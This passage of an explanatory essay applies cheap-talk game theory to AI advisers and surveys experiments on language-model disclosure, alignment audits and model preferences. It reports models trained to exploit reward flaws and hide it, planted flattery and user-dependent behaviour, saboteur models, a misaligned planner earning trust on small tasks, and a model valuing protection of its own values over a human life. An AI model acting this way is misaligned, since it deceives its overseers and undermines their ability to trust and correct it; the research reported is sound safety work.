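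The advisers also have to know that they are competing. In one of the paper's examples, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3 and hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney whose payoffs add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defense attorney designs an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, the same as if the judge convicted everyone. If the two took each other into account, the judge would be right every time.

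The theorem also assumes a common prior and advisers that can't change their rules once set. Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may become the better model as AI systems come to adapt over time. An equilibrium rules out only gains that one adviser could make alone, so the result doesn't protect against advisers that coordinate.

In another version, the user evaluates all the AIs and then consults only the one that would serve her best. The same guarantee holds, even if no single AI could tell her the best action, because any AI can get chosen by offering to be as helpful as possible. But she has to know how well each AI would serve her across all her decisions, including the rare and important ones. If she can evaluate the planners only on patrols and supply runs, a misaligned planner can build a good record on those and be chosen.

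## How do language models behave as advisers, and can their objectives be found?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the position of the running example's hypothetical planner. Each prompt described the uniform-quadratic game and gave the model the exact state, both parties' payoff formulas and its own bias, which was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The model then sent one short message to the receiver. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests.

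At a bias of 0.12, the language models' messages carried about 4.5 times as much information about the state as the most informative equilibrium allows. Their normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (messages reveal nothing about the state) to 1 (they reveal it fully), was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in that equilibrium. At a bias of 0.01, the figures were 0.96 and 0.53. The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but only a little over half as steeply.

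The models mostly reported the state plus their bias, rather than sending something like "low" or "high". A commander who knows the pattern can subtract the bias and get the exact share, so with a bias of 0.12 her loss is zero, compared with 0.0352 in the two-cell equilibrium. This can't last in the standard model, because the planner would exaggerate more once it expected her to subtract. The models behaved much the same whether the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff or stressed honesty.

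### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When asked outside the game for each party's ideal action, these four were right in 41 of 45 trials, and the other four were right in 39 of 60. So misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't explain most of the reasoning models' behavior.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many cells the equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. In a control test, they overstated the number of cells by two, giving a number for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each model named a cell of the true equilibrium, with ranges covering the four positive biases.

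| Model | Told the right number of cells | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | about 0% | about 0% |

With the right hint, some models were very accurate. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 put two boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, and the equilibrium values are 0.18 and 0.51. But when the hint gave an impossible number, GPT-5.5 mostly followed it and sent labels such as "Interval 9". Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored the false number and gave the true cells. The formula for the boundaries is standard and probably in the training data, so the other models may have been reproducing it without checking that it applied.

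Playing the equilibrium usually left the model worse off. The hint raised the model's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the receiver was a program that had learned from the model's messages how they related to the state. Such a receiver can undo any regular exaggeration, so vagueness only adds to the sender's loss.

The experiment therefore differed from the standard game, in which the planner cannot commit to full disclosure. A language model with fixed weights comes close to such a commitment when the commander can study hundreds of its messages. If it added 0.24 just once, to a commander who always subtracts 0.12, it would achieve its objective exactly, but this design couldn't reward that. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness is to their advantage.

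### How the decoder reversed the result

A program called the decoder stood in for the receiver and estimated the state from each message. One version first converted the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Sentence embeddings don't preserve the value of a number such as 0.0592, so this version recovered almost nothing, even at zero bias, where the models reported the state. As a result, nearly full disclosure looked like babbling. A version that read the number itself recovered the information.

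That version had trouble with the hint experiment because it looked for one number in each message, but a message that names a cell contains two. It hid the difference between the reasoning models and the rest, and led to a plausible but false classification of the models. Scoring the text of the messages directly, without a decoder, revealed the problem.

They also found that their method for counting cells could never return more than two. It penalized each extra cell by 5.3, while the total variation to be explained was only about 17, so even a perfect seven-cell sender was counted as having two. The equilibrium at a bias of 0.12 has two cells, so anyone who looked only at that bias could have mistaken the error for confirmation of the theory.

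### A bias written into the prompt

The experiment measures how models play an assigned role. A model can act as an adviser with a bias of 0.12 whatever objectives its training gave it, just as a person can argue either side in a debate. The commander's planner would not be given a formula to follow. If its designers scored it on whether engaged sectors held, its bias might show in which reports it mentioned or how it described the risks, and she couldn't correct for that by subtracting a number.

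A closer test would train an adviser inside the game, so that its objective came from the game's rewards. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024) that did this with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Those agents also tended to become less informative as the bias grew, but they were not language models and had no earlier training in being helpful or honest.

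### People also reveal too much

Human advisers also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the most informative equilibrium allows. As in the experiment with language models, people conveyed less when interests diverged more. The survey by Blume and colleagues describes the same pattern in many later experiments.

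Cai and Wang explained their data with a version of Crawford's model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A sender who takes no steps tells the truth. One who takes a single step expects the receiver to believe the message and exaggerates by the amount of the bias, as the language models did. Few human senders were truthful, and most took one or two steps. When the bias was large, their most common message was the highest number available, which a two-step sender would send in every state.

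This extra information did not raise people's average earnings. Trusting receivers were often paired with senders who exaggerated, and truthful senders were often paired with receivers who discounted their messages. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) also cites experiments in which receivers trusted biased messages too much and others in which they trusted them too little.

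Over-communication might be an artifact of laboratory rules, since most experiments make senders choose a number, which makes it hard to be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people, mostly students. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action either 40 or 80 above the state. These biases are 0.20 and 0.40 on the commander's scale, so babbling is the only equilibrium at the higher one. Some senders picked a number, and others could write anything.

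Free text made communication more informative than numbers did. The correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers, and the average miss was 39.0 points with text and 43.6 with numbers. The most informative equilibria would have given an average miss of about 46, so both groups communicated more than the theory allows, but the receivers' gain was modest. A receiver who understood the language models' habit would have missed by almost nothing, although that comparison is partly between real people and an ideal reader.

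Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested whether people over-communicate because they dislike lying. Participants played a game whose only equilibrium is uninformative. They played in teams of two and had to exchange opinions with their teammate on how to play. In a separate task, they reported private information to the experimenters, with no opponent.

Most senders who told the truth in the game did so because it was their best move, given what they believed about the receivers. Their truthfulness in the separate task was a poor predictor of their truthfulness in the game. It also made no difference to senders whether their opponent's earnings depended on the current round, which suggests that kindness had little effect on their choices.

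Nobody has shown that language models over-communicate for the same reason. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to be a helpful assistant, could produce the habit even if the model has no beliefs about the listener. But if people's honesty on neutral questions doesn't carry over to strategic situations, the commander shouldn't test her planner on the assumption that its honesty does.

### When models receive the messages

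Language models also act on cheap talk from others. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played four kinds of two-player game for ten rounds, and in half of the pairs each model sent a one-sentence message before every round. The models switched actions between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent of the time with them. The models that exchanged messages also settled more often on the cooperative action and earned more.

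These messages were about what a model intended to do, so the experiment doesn't test advice about a hidden fact. The models played badly without the messages. Two of the four models switched actions in more than 90 percent of transitions, even in games where one action was better whatever the partner did. The messages may have helped partly by interrupting this switching. The effect also varied with the story around the game. Communication made play steadier in 71 of 96 comparisons but less steady in five, all of which were framed as social or team situations.

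### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers have practiced finding the objectives that models learn in training by studying models whose objective they had planted. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), developers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of auditors that investigated the model found the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which also uncovered hidden goals.

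Testing a method on one model is not enough to judge it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and skepticism toward AI regulation. For each behavior, they trained some models on examples of it and others on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger training method.

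An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 percent of audits succeeded. The best tool, which raised this to 58 percent, used a second AI to write many varied openings of texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

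| Target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confessing, best tool | 87% |
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confessing, average over tools | 51% |
| Trained on examples, stronger training against confessing, average over tools | 22% |

For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best prompting methods. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22 percent, partly because the models began reporting faults they didn't have.

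Suppose the commander starts with odds of 9 to 1 that her planner is aligned, and that an aligned planner always passes an audit. If audits catch 22 percent of misaligned planners, a pass raises her odds to about 12 to 1. If they catch 58 percent, her odds rise to 21 to 1, and if they catch 87 percent, to 67 to 1. An audit can therefore be worth more than a thousand good recommendations on small matters from a planner that never makes a mistake on them. But she can't know how much a pass is worth unless she knows which kind of planner she has.

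These rates probably overstate the investigator's ability in one way, since it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. They also don't measure false accusations, because every target had something to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two harmless models alongside three saboteurs, and a person working with an auditing agent identified all five correctly. However, nobody had trained those saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

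Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than objectives that emerge from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes only a small part of a model, while a natural objective could be spread more widely. On the other hand, their investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

Even a successful audit would not give the commander a value for $b$, the bias in the standard model. A finding such as "prefers Russia's interests" gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Some of the planted behaviors also depend on who the user appears to be, so a model with such a behavior has no single bias to measure. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator usually missed this until it had the models write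 the user's side of a conversation, and they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Do models have stable preferences?

Researchers can also infer what a model values by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes. They found that larger models made more consistent choices, and that the results held when the prompts were translated, reworded or given unrelated extra text. They concluded that language models develop coherent value systems, with definite rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another.

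*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task in which the choice came up. Five models chose between the same pairs of outcomes when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes included money, saved animals, human deaths, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown.

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the exchange rates moved much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the average shift between two contexts was about 1.55-fold. For one pair in ten, the highest rate was more than 20 times the lowest. Those extremes may partly reflect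 outcomes with values close to zero, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

Some of the shifts reversed a preference. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can choose consistently within each context but make different choices when the context changes. Greater capability doesn't appear to reduce this sensitivity, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. The effect of context is also larger than ordinary noise. In a related test in which models compared countries, changing the context significantly altered one model's choices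 in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording and 5 percent for changes in the randomness of its output.

A problem's wording can matter even more when it changes what the model attends to. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which their own interest conflicted with the group's. The models chose a given option 4.3 percent of the time under one description and 68.8 percent under the other.

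So the evidence supports a rough ordering of what a model prefers, but not one fixed number. How much the commander loses depends on how the bias changes. Suppose she finds in tests that her planner adds 0.12 and subtracts that from every later report. If it adds 1.55 times as much in the field, she commits 0.066 too much and loses 0.0044. Even if it adds 2.47 times as much, she loses 0.0311, which is still less than in the two-cell equilibrium. But if the bias reverses to −0.12, she commits 0.24 too little and loses 0.0576.

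Advice that compares two sectors is more fragile. When she knew the planner's relative weight on the second sector to within 2 percent, very little concern for her loss was enough to keep its comparisons nearly honest. If that weight could lie anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.25, a 1.55-fold range, the planner would have to care roughly twelve times as much about her loss to give equally good comparisons.

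She could reduce the problem by measuring the planner's preferences in the setting where she will use it, but a major offensive is the hardest setting for her to reproduce. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the context changes what a model prefers or only its prediction of what the user expects. In the second case, the planner might have a fixed objective, and her tests would mostly measure its prediction of what she wants to hear.
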